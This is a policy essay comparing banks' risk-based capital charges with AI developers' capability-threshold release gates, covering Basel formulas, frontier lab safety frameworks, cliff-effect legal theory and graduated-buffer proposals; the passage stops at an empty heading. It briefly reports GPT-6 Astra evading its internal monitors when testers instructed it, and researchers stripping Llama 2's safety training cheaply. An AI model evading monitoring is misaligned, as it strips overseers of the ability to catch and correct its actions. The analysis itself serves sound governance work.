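# Continuous capital charges and discrete release gates: what self-assessed risk should trigger in banking and in AI

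## How a risk estimate becomes a capital charge or a release decision

Banks and developers of advanced AI models both assess the risk of their own activities, and rules in both industries tie a firm's obligations to its own assessment. A bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default and how much its traders could lose, and regulators use those figures to set how much of the bank's funding must come from its shareholders. An AI developer tests whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, or could break into well-defended computers on its own. Under the developer's own safety policy, the results help determine whether it releases the model to the public and with what protections.

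When a bank's risk estimate rises slightly, its capital requirement usually rises slightly too. A similar rise in an AI developer's estimate usually changes little until the estimate crosses a set level, and then much changes at once. Whether AI rules should borrow the banks' arrangement depends on details left out of this comparison, so this section follows one estimate through each system.

### What bank capital is for

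A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and securities, funded by $92 billion of deposits and other debt and $8 billion of shareholders' equity. If $5 billion of its loans become worthless, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the depositors lose nothing. If $10 billion become worthless, the equity is gone and the bank cannot repay everyone. Capital is the funding that absorbs losses first, which here is the $8 billion of equity. The bank has lent or invested that money along with the rest, so capital is not a reserve of cash.

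Without regulation, shareholders would often choose to have the bank hold less capital, because they keep the profits in good years while depositors, deposit insurers and sometimes taxpayers bear part of the losses in bad years. Regulators therefore set a minimum capital requirement.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into law. Since 1988 it has based minimum capital on risk-weighted assets rather than total assets, so that a bank needs more capital for a loan to a struggling restaurant than for a government bond of the same value. Each asset counts at its value multiplied by a weight, so a $10 million loan with a 50% weight counts as $5 million. A bank's total capital must be at least 8% of the weighted sum, and its common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, must be at least 4.5%.

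### From a default probability to required capital

Under the standardised approach, regulators choose the weights. Since the mid-2000s, a bank with its supervisor's permission has been able to use an internal model for credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In the simpler version the bank supplies one number for each corporate borrower, the probability of default within a year (PD). Regulators supply most of the rest, including the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default (LGD), which they put at 40% for an ordinary unsecured loan to a non-financial company. A formula then gives the capital, K, for each dollar lent:

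K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ] × M

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together; for companies, the rules set it between 12% and 24%. M adjusts for the length of the loan. The N( ) term gives the share of such borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover average losses from provisions and interest income, leaving capital for unexpected losses. Multiplying K by 12.5 gives the risk weight, and taking 8% of the weighted loan brings the charge back to K.

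For a $10 million loan with a maturity of two and a half years, the formula gives these figures:

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Required capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62% | $0.50 million |
| 1.0% | 82% | $0.66 million |
| 1.1% | 85% | $0.68 million |
| 2.0% | 102% | $0.82 million |
| 5.0% | 133% | $1.07 million |

Raising the estimate from 1.0% to 1.1% adds about $20,000 of required capital. Doubling it from 1% to 2% increases required capital by about a quarter, because capital rises most steeply for the safest borrowers and more slowly as the risk grows. The charge therefore changes continuously with the estimated risk, but not in proportion to it.

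In practice, the capital charge changes slightly less smoothly than the formula implies. Banks sort their borrowers into rating grades and apply one probability of default (PD) to each grade, so a borrower's charge moves when the borrower changes grade. The rules also set a minimum PD, 0.05% for companies, and an estimate below that doesn't reduce the charge any further.

### From trading losses to required capital

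For market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions, the classic measure is value at risk. A ten-day VaR of $20 million at the 99% level means that, according to the bank's model, the positions will lose more than $20 million over ten days only one time in a hundred. Under the rule that the Basel Committee adopted in 1996, which is also the rule that the main studies of bank behaviour examine, the charge was the larger of two amounts:

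- the previous day's VaR
- the average VaR of the last 60 trading days, times a multiplier of at least 3

With an average VaR of $20 million, the bank needed $60 million of capital. If the average rose to $21 million, it needed $63 million. A $1 million jump on a single day raised the 60-day average by less than $17,000 and the charge by only $50,000. Supervisors could raise the multiplier from 3 to as high as 4 if the bank did poorly in backtesting, the comparison of past estimates with the losses that followed. After the 2008 crisis, the Committee added a second VaR, calculated from a period of market stress.

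VaR marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but does not measure how bad they get. The Committee's newer standard replaces it with expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Banks calibrate the measure to a stressed period and assume longer horizons for positions that take longer to sell, and the basic multiplier falls to 1.5. The charge still rises smoothly with the estimate, but permission to use internal models has become more conditional. Supervisors approve models one trading desk at a time, and a desk whose model performs badly enough on the required tests has to go back to the regulators' standard formula.

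### Where banks may still use their own models

Regulators have restricted banks' use of internal models since 2008. The Basel Committee's final post-crisis package of 2017 ended them for operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures) and for most shareholdings. For loans to large companies and to other banks, it left only the simpler version, in which the bank estimates default probabilities and regulators supply the loss rates. An output floor also limits how far a bank's models can reduce its total below the standardised figure. Within those limits, banks in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan may still use their own credit-risk models.

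Countries have been slower to adopt the market-risk standard. Canada and Japan have adopted it. The EU has postponed it to January 2027, and the UK plans to introduce most of it on the same date and the part on internal models a year later. Few banks have applied to use models under the new standard, because the desk-level tests are expensive to run and banks can always use the standard formula instead.

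The largest banks in the United States calculate their capital requirement twice, once with the regulators' weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. In 2023, US agencies proposed dropping internal models for credit risk but keeping them, with permission, for market risk. They issued new proposals in March 2026. The older rules, including their use of VaR, apply until a final rule takes effect.

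### From capability tests to a release decision

AI developers have no equivalent of the capital formula. They have capability thresholds (written descriptions of dangerous abilities) and safeguards such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

OpenAI has the arrangement closest to a plain gate. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

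OpenAI has added to this framework without yet replacing it. In May 2026 it published a second document to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, while OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would have to evolve to cover training as well as deployment. By late September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues, and was still drafting a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted in November, sets out separate controls for research, staff use and public release.

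OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, gives the fullest account of how test results feed into a decision. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, with score levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. After a high score, OpenAI gathers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and slower evaluations by outside parties, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". As a safety margin, it has in some cases treated a model as over the threshold only because it could not rule that out.

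According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides whether to release a model on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't release the model until further safeguards reduce it. The bank formula uses a probability of one year in a thousand, but OpenAI attaches no probability to "acceptable", so its own leaders have to interpret the word.

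OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in about a month. In early August 2026, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That doubt was enough for OpenAI to tighten isolation and widen monitoring. In further testing, reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had included those flaws, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones, on which Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into complete attacks. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra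 met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI then considered the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, judged the remaining risk low enough, and released the model on 3 September. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instructed it to. The framework does not specify how much weight to give such a finding against a better refusal rate.

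Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, it runs early-warning tests with an alert level set below the threshold to leave time to respond. Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company generally releases it only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

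Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved furthest from a gate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and a more demanding set of responses that it thinks every leading developer should adopt. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the second set unilaterally. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain its existing filters, access controls and security. The industry-wide standard is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

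Anthropic can still release a model that crosses one of these thresholds. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the argument relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models above its threshold for automated research. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when its competitors can all make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

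Of the policy's thresholds, that research threshold comes closest to a number. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double pace, the equivalent of two normal years. Deciding whether the threshold has been met still takes judgment. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Outsiders can also reach different judgments. The evaluation group METR examined the relevant part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's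 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A capital formula could not use findings like these, because its input must be a number.

### Smooth and stepped rules

Let r be the risk estimate and f(r) the obligation that follows from it. A rule is a continuous charge if the change in f(r) can be kept as small as one likes by making the change in r small enough. A rule is a gate if f jumps at some threshold T, so that estimates just below and just above T lead to quite different duties. On a graph, a continuous charge is an unbroken line or curve, while a gate is two flat lines with a jump between them at T. A rule with many small steps falls between the two. Regulators can make it behave almost like a continuous charge by making the steps small enough, so stepped and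 continuous charges both count here as graduated obligations.

With invented numbers and a gate at 50, the three rules look like this:

| Risk estimate | Continuous charge (2 per point) | Staircase (20 per full 10 points) | Gate at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 96 | 80 | Release allowed |
| 49 | 98 | 80 | Release allowed |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | No release without stronger safeguards |
| 51 | 102 | 100 | No release without stronger safeguards |

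Whether a rule is continuous or discrete doesn't determine how severe it is. A continuous charge can be ruinous at every level of risk, and a gate can require something trivial. The form of the rule also doesn't depend on whether the underlying risk varies smoothly. For example, the pace of AI progress varies continuously, but Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where it doubles.

### Gates in banking, levels in AI

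Both industries combine continuous measures with discrete thresholds. A bank's capital charge varies smoothly with estimated risk, but it feeds into a ratio with hard minimums. Suppose a bank has $8.2 billion of capital against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8.2%. If its models raise risk-weighted assets by 3%, the ratio falls to just below the 8% minimum. Under US law, a bank that falls below the minimum must submit a plan to restore its capital, and it faces limits on growth and dividends. If its tangible equity drops to 2% of total assets, regulators must normally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. Capital buffers above the minimum make the transition more gradual, but crossing these thresholds still has abrupt consequences. Permission to use an internal model is also a gate, and losing it can change a bank's capital requirement overnight.

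AI policies also have more than one level. OpenAI's two thresholds carry different duties, and the company adjusts some safeguards between and around them. OpenAI reported that by August 2026 it was monitoring all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the monitoring to every tool-using run of Astra once it suspected that the model was Critical. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered, so it used more as OpenAI chose to monitor more work. A developer can also release a model in degrees, by giving one function to everybody and another to a short list of testers. Anthropic notes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds before its research threshold, with milder versions of the same safeguards.

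Developers also hold models back without citing a specific risk threshold. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, the company still listed the July version of its policy, which reserves the right to pause even where none of its specific commitments requires it.

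Even after these corrections, the two systems differ in how they treat changes in risk that don't cross a threshold. A bank comfortably above its minimum still needs more capital for every loan that its model rates as riskier. When an AI model moves from far below a capability threshold to just below it, the written policies mostly let the developer decide whether to add safeguards early.

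## The case for obligations that rise gradually with assessed risk

Supporters of graduated obligations object that a gate makes obligations jump suddenly at the threshold and leaves developers free everywhere below it. Their general argument comes from legal theory. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls graduated rules smooth and compares them to a dimmer. A bumpy rule, such as a gate, works like an ordinary light switch, where most of the movement does nothing and one small movement turns the light fully on. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, whether the seller is 100 or 900 feet away, but selling at 1,001 feet adds nothing.

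### Lines in the wrong place

People who have to apply a threshold often know little about where it should lie. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, compares them to someone who faces a hundred women standing in order of height and must say where "tall" begins, without knowing what the label is for. American jurors are in this position when they separate extreme recklessness, which can make a killing murder, from ordinary recklessness, which makes it manslaughter, because courts ordinarily don't tell them what sentence follows from each verdict. Some lines will therefore end up in the wrong place. Kolber argues that a slightly misplaced line makes the output only slightly wrong under a smooth rule, where consequences change gradually, but can add decades to someone's prison sentence under a bumpy rule, where they jump at the line.

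The staff who apply an AI capability threshold have a similar task. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets no number for how much help with chemical or biological weapons counts as significant. If two careful evaluators disagree slightly about a model near such a threshold, a gate can lead them to opposite conclusions about what the developer must do, while a graduated obligation would lead them to ask for slightly different safeguards. The total harm from such errors depends on how steeply the obligation rises and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

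A precisely written threshold still produces a jump. A flat $100 fine for driving above 60 miles per hour is precise but very bumpy, as Kolber points out, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is just as precise and much smoother. A smooth rule can also work without exact measurement. Under the old doctrine of contributory negligence, injured people whose own carelessness had contributed even slightly to an accident could recover nothing. Most American jurisdictions have since switched to some form of comparative negligence, which in its pure form reduces the damages by the injured person's share of the fault. Courts routinely apportion fault even though it has no unit of measurement. If a court puts the injured person's share at 5% when it should have been 7%, the award for a $100,000 loss is $2,000 too high.

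Rules with thresholds also weaken incentives between those thresholds. US federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years for trafficking 500 grams of cocaine and ten years for five kilograms, so a dealer who already has 500 grams can add another four kilograms without raising the minimum. Similarly, a release gate gives a developer little reason to make a model somewhat safer if the improvement wouldn't move it across the threshold. Under a graduated obligation, each reduction in the risk estimate lightens the developer's burden. This rewards safety improvements, but it also rewards underestimating risk, as banks with internal models have sometimes done.

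Kolber thinks the shape of a rule should follow the best theory of its purpose, so smoother is not always better. For example, the American line between felonies and misdemeanours is a crude guide to when an arrest should need a warrant, but a police officer can apply it on the spot. The argument for gradual obligations in AI therefore assumes that the protection a model needs also rises gradually with the risk estimate. That is plausible for a model that makes it steadily cheaper to find flaws in software, but less so if one last missing skill separates a harmless model from a catastrophic one.

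### Cliffs in regulation

*The Hidden Costs of Cliff Effects in Regulatory Regimes* (Viswanathan, 2016) examines how sudden jumps in obligations affect the firms subject to them. A cliff effect exists where a tiny change in some attribute of a firm has large economic consequences. Under the law at the time, US banks faced one at $10 billion of assets, where compulsory stress tests began, and another at $50 billion. Viswanathan's *The Hidden Costs of Cliff Effects in the Internal Revenue Code* gives a striking example from health insurance subsidies. A person who earned $45,960, exactly four times the federal poverty level, and paid $7,000 in premiums received a tax credit of $2,634. One more dollar of income would have eliminated the whole credit, a marginal tax rate of 263,400%.

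A rule can have a clear threshold without a sudden jump in cost. If companies with more than a million shares must pay $1 on every share, going from a million shares to a million and one costs a company $1,000,001. If the charge applies only to shares beyond the first million, that extra share costs $1, and the threshold is just as clear.

Viswanathan defends some cliffs, such as a hypothetical $1 million fine for any company that emits more than 100,000 pounds of methane a year. Companies can control their emissions, so the fine may induce them to stay below the line, as intended. He objects to cliffs that depend on something a firm can't readily control, because they penalise some firms without changing what anyone does. AI developers fall somewhere in between, because they choose how much computing power to use in training and which tools to give a model but can't dictate which dangerous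 abilities will emerge. The case for graduated obligations is therefore stronger where the duty depends on a capability score than where the rule is meant to prevent a release, since a developer can always decide not to release.

His remedy is a phaseout, which spreads the change over a range, though he concedes that it always leaves somebody worse off than the cliff did. If regulators phased in AI safeguards from a point below the old threshold, developers would take on new duties for models they could previously release freely. If the phase-in started at the threshold, models just past it would need weaker safeguards than the gate required. The case for graduated obligations is stronger with the first version, because the added burden falls on developers and the public loses no protection.

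### A risk scale for AI models

An obligation that rises gradually with risk needs a scale of risk. Established risk management uses the likelihood and severity of harm, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that frontier AI usually substitutes capability thresholds for both. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a risk scale for models that developers use in their own research, testing and production. These are often a company's most capable models, and rules that apply at public release mostly don't cover them. Developers would report three measures to a government coordinator, voluntarily at first.

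Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals that its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy, rated from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other software it could affect, rated on the same kind of scale. Because the formula multiplies these values, a very powerful model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum value of R for the most capable models.

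Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have attacked the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α)

For each group of testers, h is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence from the developer, and α is a weight for access. α is 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary queries from outside.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and restrains its use of tools when testers put it under pressure. Mehta describes what would go into the score but gives no equation.

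A high ECAR, a low CRTH or a low ARS increases the buffer, Mehta's counterpart to a capital requirement. The buffer consists of budget, time and independent audits for safety. It also brings operating limits: tighter network isolation, fewer tools, a cap on the deployment's growth rate, and compulsory outside evaluation. Laboratories whose failure would endanger the whole sector would face higher requirements, as the largest banks do.

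An appendix works through a hypothetical Model X, a research agent that has about 400 users inside a laboratory and can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Mehta puts its autonomy at 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85) and its reach at 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25). The calculation uses the top of each range so that a laboratory which discloses less faces a larger buffer.

| Measure | Model X | Illustrative line |
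|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 for the top tier |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 for the top tier |

The testers worked 1,680 hours in total. The company's own team worked 1,200 of these, which count as only 360 because the team has an independence weight of 0.3. A national AI safety institute worked 80 hours, which count as 32 because its access was limited. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the institute would need to work 1,030 more hours with its present access, or 412 more with full access to the model's internals. The measure therefore gives the company a reason to grant outsiders more access.

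Model X fails all three comparisons, so it may write only to approved destinations, loses its connection to the product pipeline until an independent audit, can't gain users or tools, and must undergo an outside evaluation.

These consequences look less gradual than the formulas. Mehta gives no equation that turns the three measures into a buffer, as the Basel formula turns a default probability into capital, and in the example each measure matters only for which side of a threshold it falls on. Mehta attributes the top-tier ECAR to the laboratory's partial disclosure of the model's tools, but if the laboratory had disclosed enough to fix autonomy at exactly 0.70, the score would have been 5.25 × 10²⁵, still 5% over the threshold. The scheme in its present form raises obligations in large steps, although Mehta offers all the numbers as placeholders for a pilot to replace, and a pilot could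 choose many small tiers.

### Trailing measures and sudden triggers

Mehta expects developers to time their releases around any fixed threshold, or to hide progress as they approach it. The base buffer would therefore depend on trailing measures, which cover a recent period, so a good score on the day of a test would gain a developer little. The period would last from a few weeks to a few quarters, because AI moves faster than the credit cycle. A Capability Surge Index would track how quickly total ECAR was rising across the most important laboratories, along with faster signals such as benchmark trends. When the index rose, the coordinator would decide whether to tighten everyone's buffers and would have to explain its decision publicly.

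To guard against manipulation of the scores themselves, Mehta proposes standard tables for rating autonomy and reach, publication of both the laboratory's figure and the standardised one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

A trailing measure reacts late to a sudden gain in ability. Mehta accepts this and keeps some abrupt triggers. If the result of a dangerous-capability test crosses a level declared in advance, controls tighten at once, regardless of the trailing figures. Mehta's detailed proposal, though modelled on bank capital, therefore still relies on a gate for the most acute dangers.

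The relative scales for autonomy and reach create a different problem. If the industry's most autonomous system becomes much more autonomous, an older model's autonomy score, A, falls although the model hasn't changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect when developers judge risk against moving baselines, because absolute risk can rise across the industry undetected. Mehta regards the rescaling as an advantage for a system that monitors the whole sector, but it is hard to see why rescaling should reduce the safeguards on a particular model.

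### A reserve that grows with revenue

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI, made a simpler proposal on the forum LessWrong in 2026. He suggested that AI developers hold a financial reserve set as a percentage of token revenue, the money they earn from the text their models process and produce. His illustrative rates depend on the model's capability and how well anyone can check its behaviour. The last column shows the reserve for a developer with $10 billion in token revenue.

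| Type of model | Reserve rate | Reserve on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with formal proofs covering more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% | $0.1–0.3 billion |
| General, with standard tests passed and outside red-teaming | 5–10% | $0.5–1 billion |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

The tiers still raise the reserve in steps. It doubles between the top of the middle tier and the bottom of the highest one, so a developer near that boundary would face the kind of sudden increase that the proposal might have avoided. The ranges within tiers leave room for finer grading, but Chatwell doesn't specify how to place a model inside them.

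Chatwell hopes that investors would do much of the enforcement. A reserve ties up money and lowers the return on a company's shares, so investors would value a developer of hard-to-verify models less highly, which would give it a reason to build models that others can check. He prefers this to fines because he doubts that companies would set money aside for fines they might never have to pay. A reader objected that people who worry about AI mainly fear extinction, not financial losses. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but answered that policymakers can probably put pressure on companies only through money.

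Basing the reserve on revenue leaves a gap, however. A laboratory could run a dangerous model entirely in-house, earn no token revenue from it and so owe no reserve. Mehta's buffers cover such models.

### What could play the part of capital

Bank capital absorbs losses, and it also gives shareholders more to lose, so they have a reason to be cautious before losses occur. An AI developer's equity could compensate the victims of a fraud or a power cut, up to a point, but it could not undo an engineered pandemic. For the worst risks, any substitute for capital therefore has to prevent harm. Some candidates do this directly, while others only make it more expensive to take risks.

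Financial requirements are the easiest obligations to adjust in small amounts, but on their own they only raise a developer's costs. A larger reserve does not make the model itself less dangerous, so any reduction in harm has to come from how the developer responds. A company that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible firm could not pay.

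Insurance premiums could rise smoothly with risk, but insurance gives policyholders less reason to be careful, since someone else pays. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm on balance only when the insurer's inspections, risk-based prices and refusals of cover outweigh that effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, believes this could happen for catastrophic AI risks, but it would probably take a law requiring cover, and preferably a specialised insurer that the large developers own together.

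AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an independent index of its safety practices, which is very close to a continuous charge. With an expected loss of 2% a year and a premium for uncertainty, the payments would be 10–14% of the sum insured. Five laboratories paying $10 million each could support $350–500 million of cover at first. These laboratories already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to the proposal, so a surcharge within a $10 million bill would hardly change their decisions. The bonds also cannot be priced without the safety index. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that such bonds cannot replace standard setting, underwriting and auditing.

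A tax has one advantage over a reserve. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax can pay for regulators' own expertise as well as discourage an activity. Better supervision could then reduce harm. They also list drawbacks, including the difficulty of measuring the taxed activity and the chance that it moves elsewhere.

Testing produces information, so a thousand more hours of red-teaming make a model safer only if someone fixes the weaknesses they reveal or restricts the model because of them. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and treats the hours as a measure of how uncertain the risk estimate is. Testing therefore works best when its results change some other safeguard, and requiring a set number of hours without that link would mostly add expense.

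A developer can delay a release by as little as a day. Delay postpones harm from the model, and it prevents harm if people use the time, for example to fix software flaws that the model has found. If nobody does, the same danger arrives later and the developer has only lost revenue. Delaying a public release also doesn't reduce the risk from a model that the company is already using internally.

Limits on access reduce the chance of misuse because fewer people can attempt it. They are also easy to grade by number of users, volume of requests or function. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would let anyone download small models meant for learning. Models for research and business would come with registration, identity checks and usage controls that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems. Independent evaluation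 bodies, not developers, would assign the tiers.

This works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. A company that hosts a model can slow down or cut off a suspicious user, or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies or gradually restrict access to them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable Meta model, for less than $200 of computing.

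Monitoring prevents harm when it catches an attack or an unwanted action early enough for someone to intervene. A developer can monitor more activity, or examine it more closely, as its risk estimate rises, though this takes more computing power. Monitoring also covers internal use, which limits on public access don't. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, so the same amount of monitoring may protect less as models improve.

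Access limits and monitoring are a better basis for graduated AI obligations than financial requirements, even though financial requirements most resemble bank capital. Limits and monitoring reduce harm without relying on how shareholders respond, and a regulator can still increase them gradually.

### Whether the numbers would mean anything

Mehta raises the hardest objection to the whole approach, which is that bank ratios, to the extent that they work, depend on conditions that AI lacks. Auditors can check a bank's assets against its liabilities, but no accounting identity constrains an AI capability score. Nobody constantly reprices an AI laboratory's safety the way lenders and investors reprice a bank's risk. Supervisors have perhaps weeks to respond to an AI advance, compared with years for a credit boom. A central bank can lend to a bank whose buffers fail, but no institution can reverse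 the spread of a misaligned system. A critic could say that ECAR and its companions base estimates on other estimates, and that ratios and tiers would give false assurance by importing the "appearance of rigour".

Mehta replies that the measures are tools to be calibrated, and discarded if they fail. Mehta adds that only the function of the Basel rules should carry over to AI. The planned trials would simulate events such as an insider stealing an internal agent. They would record how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports, how long the compromise lasted and whether laboratories adopted the recommended fixes.

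The reply is only partly convincing. Such exercises could show that the reporting system works, but not that a model with twice the ECAR is twice as dangerous, or more dangerous at all. A bank can backtest its value at risk against actual trading results every day, but AI catastrophes are too rare to test a catastrophe score in the same way. Supporters of graduated obligations can answer that a gate depends on the same poor evidence and hides the uncertainty by reducing it to a yes or no. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers gates for their accuracy, but it doesn't make the score more reliable.

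The harm from an inaccurate risk score depends on what the obligation requires. If regulators overestimate a model's risk, extra monitoring still provides some protection, while an extra reserve mainly ties up money. An underestimate is dangerous in both cases, particularly when it lets a developer do less than before. Mehta's buffers would loosen when progress slowed, partly because rules that visibly relax may survive changes of government. The coordinator would then be reducing safeguards based on an index that nobody had yet checked against real harm.

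## The case for fixed gates

Under a fixed gate, a developer cannot do slightly less because an index has fallen slightly. Defenders of gates see this rigidity as the main advantage of the approach, and it matters most for decisions that are all-or-nothing and irreversible.

### Decisions that nobody can divide or undo

A developer can widen access to a hosted model by degrees, but publishing the weights is all or nothing, because a file released to many people soon reaches everyone. At some level of risk, the decision therefore has to switch from publishing to withholding. A charge on publication keeps that threshold but lets the developer decide where it falls, because the developer will publish whenever it expects to gain more than the charge.

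It is also worth waiting for information before an irreversible decision, even when release looks good on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing $2 billion of benefits, and a 5% chance of being dangerous and causing $20 billion of damage with no benefits. Three more months of testing would cost $0.2 billion and show whether the model is safe.

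| Decision | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = $0.9 billion |
| Test first, publish only if safe | 0.95 × 2 − 0.2 = $1.7 billion |
| Host the model now, withdraw it after $2 billion of damage if dangerous | 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = $1.8 billion |

Publishing the weights at once has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth nearly twice as much. For the hosted model, waiting is slightly worse than releasing, because withdrawing it would prevent most of the damage. The argument supports a gate on publishing weights much more strongly than a gate on every release. It assumes the tests are informative.

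Experts disagree about whether open models need separate thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. Respondents from the private sector tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while other respondents tended to support them (+0.52).

Criminal law has a similar problem with prison. In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg (2021) accepts that punishment should ideally rise smoothly with culpability, then examines the obstacles. Judges can adjust fines by the dollar and sentences by the day, but a person is either in custody or not, and even a short detention before trial is associated with worse outcomes in court. Halfway houses, home confinement and GPS tracking add intermediate levels of restriction, but there is still a sharp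 jump in severity between these and prison.

Her examples also suggest the main reply, which is that most of the decision can be split into steps. Some European prisons let inmates out for work, study or weekends with their families, and Rhode Island lets eligible people swap a prison term for house arrest of twice the length, with electronic monitoring. A developer can likewise host a model first, widen access as evidence comes in, and decide later whether to release the weights, though that last step can't be split.

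### Where harm rises steeply

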